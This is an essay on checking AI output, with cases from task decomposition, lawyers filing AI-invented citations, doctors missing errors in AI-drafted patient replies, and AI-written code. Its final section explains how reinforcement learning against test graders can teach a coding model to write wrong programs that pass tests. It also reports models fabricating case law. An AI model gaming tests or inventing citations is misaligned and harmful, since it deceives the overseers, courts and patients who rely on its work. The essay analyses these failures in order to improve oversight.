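Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make this kind of splitting a general rule for AI agents that delegate to other agents or people. Under their "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

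This rule changes a task whose output is hard to check, whereas a simple rule based on ease of checking would forbid it. Ease of checking is only one of 11 task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues consider. Another is criticality, their term for importance. They also want mandatory checks for some kinds of tasks, such as financial transactions, even where skipping the checks would be more efficient.

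The idea has worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that errs on 1% of moves would typically fail after about 100. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, called a small language model separately for each move, repeating the call until one answer was three votes ahead. They completed the puzzle without a mistake. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion times.

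Each move required at least three answers. The puzzle comes already divided into moves, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a series of correct moves will always solve it. Most work has none of these advantages. Tan also warns that different models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement proves little until someone has compared it with trusted answers.

Some work cannot be split into checkable parts. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) recommends giving every part with a definite right answer to ordinary software, giving the rest to the AI, and checking the AI's output where possible. Where no check exists, it recommends letting the AI do the work anyway. Tan gives that work to a person instead, which is safer if the person can judge it. Ten of the 17 units in the spar analysis depended on a human decision.

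The whole can fail even if every part has a check. None of the 17 units failed, and the one that applied the criteria passed because it applied them correctly, but the stress question was still unresolved. Parts of a requirement can also be missing from every unit. Tan warns that if reviewers look only at what the gates are thought to leave out, anything missing from both the gates' list and the reviewers' list is "checked by no one".

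Parts that work separately can also interfere with each other. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) study a simulated warehouse robot whose steering program comes from a language model. The robot can locate a nearby worker accurately only while turning slowly. A steering program that turns the robot too fast can still pass its own tests, because they replace the robot's sensors with ideal stand-ins that are accurate at any speed. In the complete robot, the same program could steer too close to the worker. Damera and colleagues prove that no number of these tests can rule out this kind of fault.

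To fix this, they calculate the steering program's requirement from the other parts' assumptions about it, which here adds limits on turning speed. A program they wrote to that requirement met it in all 30 runs of the complete simulated robot, but 30 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The method also works only if engineers have stated every other part's assumptions precisely.

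### What splitting costs

Each extra part adds a chance of failure. If 17 parts are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole job is right only 84% of the time. Making the work checkable can be the hardest part. In the programming benchmark *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 98% of problems, formal specifications for 57% and proofs for 14% when it did each task separately. It produced all three for only 7%. Newer models may do better, but an institution that insisted on a proof would have had to reject most of GPT-5.5's correct programs.

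Splitting work among several agents helps with some tasks and harms others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily, but teams did 39% to 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones. By the paper's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

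Each part also needs instructions that define success. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, ran coding agents 64 times on small tasks, some with an ordinary request and some with an explicit contract. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, so the contracts made no difference to correctness. The contracts gave reviewers better evidence in 22 of 30 comparisons and worse evidence in none. With contracts, the agents took 38% longer and processed 13% more text. The reviewers were AI models and Schmalbach did not measure their time, so it is unclear whether the contracts reduced the work of checking.

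Tomašev and colleagues accept that splitting and delegating a simple task can take more effort than the task is worth, and recommend doing short, predictable, low-stakes tasks directly. They also expect that people asked to approve too many small steps will start approving them without proper checks. Splitting a task may therefore reduce the check cost c of each part and still lower the detection rate d, because the same few people have many more checks to do.

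## Court filings: a cheap check that lawyers skip

Hundreds of lawyers have filed AI output in court without checking it. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation gives the name of a case and the volume and page where it appears. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in seconds whether the case exists. Language models sometimes invent cases, including page numbers and quotations.

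The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

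### Who files invented cases

Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five cases a day in both periods, so the flow in 2026 looks heavy but fairly steady.

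An entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI made up. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He leaves out mere accusations, and he cannot count false citations that judges never noticed or wrote about. Many entries record only a warning. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with an order to pay money. The median amount was $3,000.

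The database doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI, though the number is probably large. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports a study by MIT and the University of Southern California that found AI-generated text in one in five complaints. The database's total of 2,184 could therefore mean that errors are rare, or that courts seldom catch them.

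People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to find out who the lawyers are. Half of the 129 firms and public offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, and in 18 of them it was some version of ChatGPT.

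Pfefferkorn thinks heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff help explain the pattern. That is plausible, but her figures don't show that small firms check less often than large ones. Small firms may write more of the briefs, and large ones may settle such problems before a judge writes about them. Her sample does include large firms, such as K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers. It also includes AI products made for lawyers, so banning ChatGPT would not solve the problem.

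### A brief with no invented cases

In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer over a brief that would have passed a search for invented cases. She had signed it on behalf of her firm and another of its lawyers, who were appealing a trial court's order to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, none of which is an invented case. Elrod observes that AI errors now often consist of false quotations or false statements of law attached to real cases.

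The brief attributed four made-up quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision. It also said that the court hearing the case had reversed sanctions in *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, when that court had affirmed them. The brief said that nobody had served a formal motion for sanctions in the current case, but one of the opponents had.

The court asked the lawyer how she had verified the brief. She said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked directly about AI, she admitted using it but said it had only helped her organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. She described no steps to verify the facts, and the court concluded that she had taken none.

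She had to pay $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming. The firm still won its appeal. A month before fining her, the court had set aside the $33,000 order for reasons unrelated to the false quotations.

### Looking a case up and reading it

A database search shows whether a cited case exists, but somebody has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the claim. That can take a few minutes if the brief gets the outcome backwards, or hours if the claim concerns a fine point in a long opinion.

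In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide citation errors into five kinds. They inserted these errors into excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether an AI agent could find them. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 and could search legal databases and the web.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share the agent found |
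|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | a database search | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | a database search | 97.1% |
| The quoted words are not in the case | the text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | the text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | the text with official page numbers | 18.2% |

Someone who has opened the decision can still spot a false quotation quickly by searching for the words. Sixteen of the 21 errors in *Fletcher* were false quotations. Finding the error about *Lewis* required some reading, but not much.

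The agent did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones. A newer model would have the same difficulty. The agent also missed about one in six unsupported claims, so a lawyer who used it would still have to read the cases. The detection figures don't show how often it flagged correct citations as wrong.

A search for invented cases can become less useful as AI improves. Suppose a tool's output contains 80 citations to invented cases and 20 to real cases that don't support the claim. Looking up every case catches 80% of these errors. If a better tool invents only five cases but still misdescribes the same 20, the search catches five of 25 errors. Its detection rate d falls to 20%, while its cost c stays the same. A lawyer who finds that every case exists may feel reassured even though the search now misses most errors.

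A dispute in Delaware shows how an error can survive quick checks. In January 2026, the defendants in a case over legal fees pointed out fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. It still cited one decision for a principle about company directors' financial interests that does not appear in that decision. Without the quotation marks, there was no exact wording to search for, so only someone who read the decision would find the error. The lawyer insisted that the cited cases were real.

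Models also still invent citations outright. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models, which produced more than 8,000 citations, or roughly ten per document. GPT-5.1, from 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one error. Newer models also cited more cases per document and drew on less familiar ones, which take longer to verify.

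Many US decisions are available only through paid databases, so someone without a subscription may be unable to tell an invented case from one that is hard to find. Canada's free database, CanLII, makes this much easier. A filer who can't find a case can leave it out, but opponents and judges have to deal with what was filed, and may spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

### What courts require

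Some US courts have written rules for this problem, while others rely on existing duties. In case SC2026-0673, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended its rule on signatures so that, since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers both lawyers and people without one, and it applies equally to minor disputes and murder trials. A judge who finds a false statement can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

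Several Florida circuits used to require filers to disclose any use of AI and certify that their documents were accurate. The Florida Supreme Court now forbids such local requirements because they made filers' obligations vary across the state. Filers therefore don't have to mention AI, but they are responsible for their citations whether a person or an AI wrote them.

The Florida wording clearly covers invented cases. It is less clear whether a real case that doesn't support the claim is "accurately cited", though the signer also represents that there are good grounds for the document. Other courts have been more explicit. In a February 2026 ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, the Tenth Circuit said a lawyer's fundamental duty is to confirm that cited cases exist and "stand for the propositions for which they are cited". AEI's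 *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes a similar statement from the Sixth Circuit, which applies the duty "no matter the tools attorneys use".

According to The Daily Record (2026), New York's Part 161 requires people who use AI for court papers to understand what it can and can't do, and to make sure their papers are accurate and contain no fictitious authority. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring every filer to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-generated text. Many commenters thought this unnecessary because lawyers already had to submit accurate information, and the court dropped the idea.

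All these courts allow AI and make the signer responsible for checking. This is close to the checking principle, but the court receives only a signature, which a lawyer can supply without opening any of the cited cases. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had their names on filings with AI-generated citations that nobody had verified, and that all five had broken the rule on signatures.

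### How much time AI saves after checking

If lawyers have to read every case the AI cites, the AI may not save them much time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj argues that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. His first premise is that AI text has no reliable connection to reality and doesn't reveal how the AI arrived at it. His second is that lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not to mislead the court, so they can't accept a small share of errors in exchange for speed.

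*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply to Yuvaraj on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that lawyers have always had to verify things, including memos from junior colleagues and drafts by partners. On this view, AI moves the work from writing to editing, and editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from a blank page. The gains vary by task, so a tool unsuitable for legal research may still be useful for other parts of a case. The reply also notes that Yuvaraj offers no studies of how long lawyers spend on each step, though it provides no such measurements itself beyond mentioning a study of firms that use these tools.

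A practising lawyer responded in the comments that the paradox does hold for legal research. Textbooks and ordinary databases don't contain invented cases, so AI research requires a kind of checking that older methods didn't. The lawyer added that someone has to look for what the AI left out, too.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as extra work created by AI. Suppose a brief takes ten hours by hand: three to find the cases, four to read them and three to write. With AI, the lawyer spends half an hour on instructions, an hour on editing, four hours reading the cited cases and another hour replacing those that turn out to be useless. The total is six and a half hours, so AI saves three and a half hours even though the lawyer reads every case. But if the lawyer would have cited familiar cases without rereading them, the manual brief might have taken only six hours, half an hour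 less than with AI.

A controlled trial could settle much of this. Researchers would give lawyers comparable tasks, assign AI at random, and record the time for drafting, checking and repair separately. Independent experts who didn't know which documents involved AI would then look for errors, including missing cases. The trial should cover several tasks, such as court briefs, contracts and letters to clients, and should compare times only at equal accuracy. Otherwise, lawyers who skipped the check would look the most productive. If AI saved no time on briefs at equal accuracy, Yuvaraj would be right about them. Savings on other tasks would support the reply in Slaw.

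The GDPval figures for GPT-5 suggest a small saving on professional work, but they are averages over many occupations and the model is now old. Lawyers who use AI to sort documents for litigation save far more, partly because they are allowed to check only a sample, whereas a brief has to be right about every case it cites.

### Why a lawyer might skip the check

In the ten-hour example, a lawyer who doesn't read the cases finishes in an hour and a half. Skipping that check saves five hours, which is more than AI saves a lawyer who does read them. Huang and colleagues' model of delegation shows when a rational worker would take that shortcut.

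In the default example, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure, a difference of 14. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, a difference of 26. A worker of medium efficiency (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) spends 2.5 units of effort doing the task by hand, and a full check of the AI's output takes 1 unit. The institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own payoff.

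The share of AI errors that a check catches depends on the effort spent, s, and the worker's checking skill, α:

1 − 1/(1 + 2αs).

For the first small amount of effort, this share rises at a rate of 2α. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and a worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand, which takes 2.5 units and succeeds 75% of the time. The worker therefore gains from starting to check if

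0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 2.5) × 2α > 1,

which means that α must exceed about 0.18. For the institution, the condition is

0.35 × (26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5) × 2α > 0.3,

so it wants checking as soon as α exceeds about 0.02.

Between the two thresholds, the institution wants a check that the worker has no reason to do, because the worker bears all the effort but only part of the loss from a mistake. For example, a worker with a skill of 0.1 would catch one AI error in six with a full check. The check would take 1 unit of the worker's effort and return only 0.47 units to the worker, while the institution would gain 1.09 units and give up 0.3.

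The effort of checking matters more here than the loss from failure. Doubling the worker's loss from failure, from 6 to 12, would lower the worker's threshold from 0.18 to 0.11. Even if success and failure mattered as much to the worker as to the institution, the threshold would fall only to about 0.08. Making the check easier may therefore do as much as raising the penalty for a mistake.

A worker with a skill of 0.1 won't go back to doing the task by hand, either, because delegating it without checking leaves the worker 1.1 units better off than manual work, though it leaves the institution 1.85 units worse off. With these numbers, the institution benefits from giving workers access to AI only if their skill is above about 0.37, because less skilled workers either don't check or check too little.

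Huang and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration, so the thresholds don't measure the gap for lawyers. The model also assumes an employer, and half the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were lawyers working alone. For them, the relevant gap is between the lawyer and the client, the other side and the court, who bear the rest of the loss. One New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

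Sanctions move some of the loss back to the lawyer, but perhaps not enough. If an hour is worth $300 to the lawyer in the ten-hour example, skipping the check saves $1,500. A $3,000 penalty outweighs that only if the lawyer is more likely than not to pay it. The brief might contain no errors, or the other side might not notice them. Damage to a lawyer's reputation can cost much more than the fine, and some courts impose more than fines. Vaquill describes a June 2026 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Courts also tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit errors quickly. This encourages prompt corrections, but it makes skipping the check less risky for anyone prepared to apologise.

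### Asking for evidence of the check

An institution that permits AI because its output is easy to check needs evidence that somebody checks it. Training and a written policy aren't enough. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed the Delaware brief chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards. Sparing the firm was fair because it had made an effort, but the decision gives other firms more reason to write a policy than to find out whether anyone follows it.

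Before ruling, Will required the lawyer to explain who had written the prompts, how the AI's text got into the brief, which tools the staff had used to check citations, and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. This information would have been useful from the start, and a firm could record it for every filing. The record would show that someone had opened the cases but not that they had read them well, and reviewers who check can still miss errors.

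A court could instead ask filers to attach the passage they rely on for each citation. This would take little time for a lawyer who had read the case. The other side and the judge could then confirm with a word search that the passage exists and decide whether it supports the claim. An AI could pick out the passages too, but a false one would be easy to detect. Similarly, anyone who submits a proof to Lean has to write it in a form the software can check.

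Courts can check for invented cases themselves instead of relying on the filer. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings automatically when they arrive, or even before. Once the software is in place, searching for every cited case would cost very little per filing, and nobody could skip it.

Court staff could then read a few of the cited cases at random. If two of a brief's 20 citations misdescribe a case, reading five of them gives a 45% chance of including at least one. A lawyer who expected such an audit would have much more reason to read the cases first. The other side's lawyers would still have to find any decision that the AI had left out because it went against the argument, since neither the audit nor the attached passages would reveal it.

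## Medical messages drafted by AI: a quick check that misses errors

Many of the lawyers in the court cases never did the check. Doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients have to open each draft before sending it, but they still send some that contain errors.

Many patients can write to their doctors through a secure website. They sent 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*), and hospitals hope AI can help staff keep up. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at a Dutch university hospital. One language model sorts the message by topic. Another drafts a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record, such as allergies and current medicines. The doctor sees the message and the draft, and starts either from the draft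 or from a blank page. The software doesn't let anyone send the draft straight away.

A rule that permits AI use when the output is quick to check would allow AI-drafted medical messages. The message can wait until a doctor has checked it, and reading and editing a draft of about 50 words takes two or three minutes. A rule based on importance might forbid this use, since a wrong reply can keep a seriously ill patient at home.

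### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this check in the journal npj Digital Medicine. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI drafts to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medicine name
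- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. The detection rate d was therefore about one third, so under the earlier formula this check leaves two-thirds of the expected harm in place, however little time it takes.

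For each draft that contained an error, 35% to 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent it without any edits, and at least four others edited the text but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, so a hospital that asked them whether the check was working would have been wrongly reassured.

The study had only 20 doctors, and they may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. All of them worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing unaided.

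Doctors did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a record of treatments, such as a splint, that nobody had given. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced doctor left it in. One fabrication is far too few to establish a detection rate, but a treatment that never happened may be easier to catch than a missing warning. Accurate advice about stomach viruses is still the wrong reply for a child with ketoacidosis. To see that, the doctor has to work out what is wrong with the child, which is most of the work of writing a reply. This doesn't explain why so many doctors missed the misspelt medicine, since that error was visible in the draft.

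### Time saved and edits made

The Dutch hospital logged how long 100 doctors took over 919 real messages in 2024. These are median times in seconds, so the first two columns don't add up to the third:

| How the doctor replied | Before starting to write | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, replacing almost all of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, keeping a substantial part | 53 | 74 | 153 |

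Doctors who kept much of the draft spent less time writing but took longer to start, presumably because they were reading it. Overall they saved four seconds, which could easily be due to chance. Even if the saving is real, five more seconds of checking would cancel it. Replies based on drafts were longer, at 54 words against 34, so patients may have got more for the same effort from doctors.

The doctors wrote most of the replies largely themselves. They started from a blank page for 42% of replies, replaced almost all of the draft in 33%, and kept a substantial part of it in 25%. A typical reply in that last group contained 86% of the draft's words. The drafts came from GPT-4, and doctors would probably keep more of a current model's text.

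Biro's results show that edits are poor evidence that doctors are catching errors. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. Doctors in that study edited consultation notes from an experimental AI, and independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care the notes described, though the evaluators' judgement may have been unreliable.

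The largest body of evidence from live use covers 983,154 replies from Columbia University's medical centre. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that turnaround time rose by 8.6% after the centre introduced AI drafts, but was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Turnaround includes the time a message sits unread, so it is a poor measure of how long the doctor worked. Doctors may also have chosen drafts for the easiest questions. The study didn't measure accuracy.

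Elsewhere the time savings are small. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes one pilot in which support staff saved 23 seconds per reply and clinicians saved three. In another pilot, clinicians felt less burdened and exhausted even though they spent as long on their messages as before. That relief is a benefit, but it might also mean they were thinking less about each answer. At a New York health system, staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) notes that the AI also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review.

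### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on it and found that people monitor automation badly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do for a doctor with a full inbox. They also concluded that experts are as prone to it as novices, and that simple practice or training doesn't remove it.

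An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
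|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the cases right after bad advice. Good advice raised the scores in the middle column, so only part of the gap in the table is due to bad advice.

A separate problem is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this by having people search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe and various colleagues have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

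People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly, or because their minds drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

Reading a message differs from scanning an image, so Wolfe's percentages may not carry over to doctors. The rarity of errors also can't be the main reason for Biro's result, because 22% of those drafts were wrong. But Wolfe's findings suggest that doctors could do even worse in a real inbox, where an error as dangerous as the one about the sick child is presumably much rarer.

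### When the AI gets better

If errors are harder to catch when they are rarer, some of the benefit of a better AI is lost. Suppose doctors review 10,000 drafts from an AI that errs in 10% of them, and catch 90% of the errors. They then review 10,000 drafts from a successor that errs in 1%, but catch only 60% of the errors. The number of missed errors falls from 100 to 40, whereas it would have fallen to 10 if doctors had still caught 90%.

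| | Older AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the doctors catch | 900 | 60 |
| Errors that reach patients | 100 | 40 |

The AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that reach patients falls only 2.5-fold. This assumes that the share of errors caught falls to 60%. Wolfe's figures give a milder result. When targets became 50 times rarer, missed targets fell about 12-fold, from 3.5% of all searches to 0.3%.

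Patients are still better off with the better AI. The share of errors that doctors miss would have to rise tenfold, from 10% to 100%, to cancel out a tenfold improvement. Doctors like those in Biro's simulation already miss two-thirds of the errors, so even if they stopped catching any, an AI that made a tenth as many errors would reduce the errors reaching patients by a factor of at least 6.7.

As the AI improves, the value of the check falls faster than the number of errors. If reviewing a draft takes a minute, doctors spend about 11 minutes per error caught with the older AI and nearly three hours with the better one. At some point the hospital should either find a more effective check or drop this one to save the doctors' time.

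A hospital can't tell when it has reached that point by counting corrections, because a doctor who changes nothing may have received a good draft or may have stopped reading. In the example, corrections fall from 900 to 60, so a hospital that relied on that count would overestimate how much the AI had improved.

### Planting errors to measure the detection rate

Airports face the same difficulty because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a prohibited item into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the item, then tells the screener it was a test. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that this lets airports measure the detection rate.

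A hospital could do the same with messages. The software would insert a known error into a draft, such as a wrong dose, and record whether the doctor corrected it. If the doctor tried to send the message with the error still in it, the software would block the message and point out the error. The block would have to be extremely reliable, because an inserted error that reached a patient could harm them.

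If the true detection rate is around 60%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

planted errors. A margin of 5 points takes about 370. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to write each convincing error, and the reviewing doctor needs two and a half minutes to deal with it. The 92 errors then cost about 19 hours of work. To find 92 natural errors at an error rate of 1%, a second doctor would have to read about 9,200 drafts, which at two and a half minutes each takes over 380 hours. The second doctor would miss some too.

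The method works better for a department than for a person. If one draft in 100 contains a planted error and each doctor reviews 20 drafts a day, 50 doctors will see 92 planted errors in about nine working days. A single doctor would need about two years, and by then the hospital would probably have changed the AI and would have to start again.

The measurement depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some of the inserted images look artificial, which may undermine the method. Crude errors in medical drafts would similarly make doctors look better at catching errors than they are. Reusing errors that doctors have caught is more realistic, but it favours the ones that are easy to catch. Complaints and incident reports would be a better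 source, because they contain errors that doctors missed.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. These bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there. Such false alarms are a serious drawback in cancer screening, where they can frighten healthy people, but they matter less for messages, where a doctor would usually just rewrite a good draft.

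Planted errors could therefore improve the check as well as measure it. Later experiments partly support this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that mixing test items into the search helped, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards did. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not increase detection beyond what double screening achieved.

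Having a second person check each message would take far longer than the few seconds that the draft saves, and many errors would still get through. If two doctors each missed two-thirds of errors independently, together they would miss 44%. The real figure would probably be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone: 15 of Biro's 20 doctors missed the one about the sick child.

Having a language model check the drafts is cheaper than having a physician do it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's findings with a physician's on 100 drafts at Stanford. The model found 29% of the errors the physician had labelled when it saw the patient's message, the draft and basic information from the record, and 58% when it also saw up to five past replies to similar messages. The past replies helped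 because they showed how the hospital's own clinicians handle such questions.

If this checker and a doctor who catches a third of errors missed errors independently, together they would catch about 72%. That would be a large improvement, but it assumes that the doctor acts on every correct warning. Even with the past replies, 56% of the checker's warnings were wrong by the physician's labels. Doctors who learn that most warnings are false may start to dismiss them all. A newer model might do better, and a hospital could plant errors to test whether doctors catch more with the checker than without it.

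Hospitals can also reduce what the doctor has to check. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while changes to scheduling took the most time overall because they were so common. Ordinary software could fill in appointment details from the hospital's calendar, leaving the doctor more time for the medical content.

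For messages about symptoms, the software could hide the draft until the doctor has recorded how urgent the message seems. The doctor would then have to think about the sick child before reading about stomach viruses. This would probably take up the few seconds that a draft now saves, so a hospital should first plant errors in some drafts and test whether doctors catch more of them this way.

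## AI-written code: tests, AI reviewers and human maintainers

A programmer can check much of an AI's code by running it, whereas a doctor has to read an AI's draft to check it. An automated test gives a program an input and compares the result with the correct answer. Large projects have thousands of tests, and a computer can often run them all in minutes whenever someone changes the code. A rule that permits AI use when each check takes little effort would therefore permit AI-written code almost everywhere.

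Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Suppose a function should return the number of days in a month, and the tests cover January 2025, April 2025 and February 2024. A function that always returns 29 for February, but is otherwise correct, passes all three tests and is wrong about February in three years out of four. Software teams therefore often have a second AI read the code, and a person usually decides whether to accept it. In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, that person is a maintainer, often a volunteer.

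### Training a model against a test

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores each attempt. Graders for code often just run tests, so they reward a program that wrongly gives February 29 days as much as a correct one if both pass the tests.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at programming tasks before such training and another 100 afterwards:

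| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong, but passes the tests | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong, and fails the tests | 60 | 10 |

The error rate p has fallen from 70% to 40%. But the tests now catch only 10 of 40 wrong programs, down from 60 of 70, so the detection rate d has dropped from 86% to 25%. The number of wrong programs that pass the tests has tripled, from 10 to 30. A team that looked only at the pass rate would see it rise from 40% to 90%.

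These numbers are based on the assumption that passing the tests without doing the task is easier to learn than doing the task. With thorough tests, it should be harder. Either way, a team can't measure d once and rely on the figure for a later model that has trained on similar tests.

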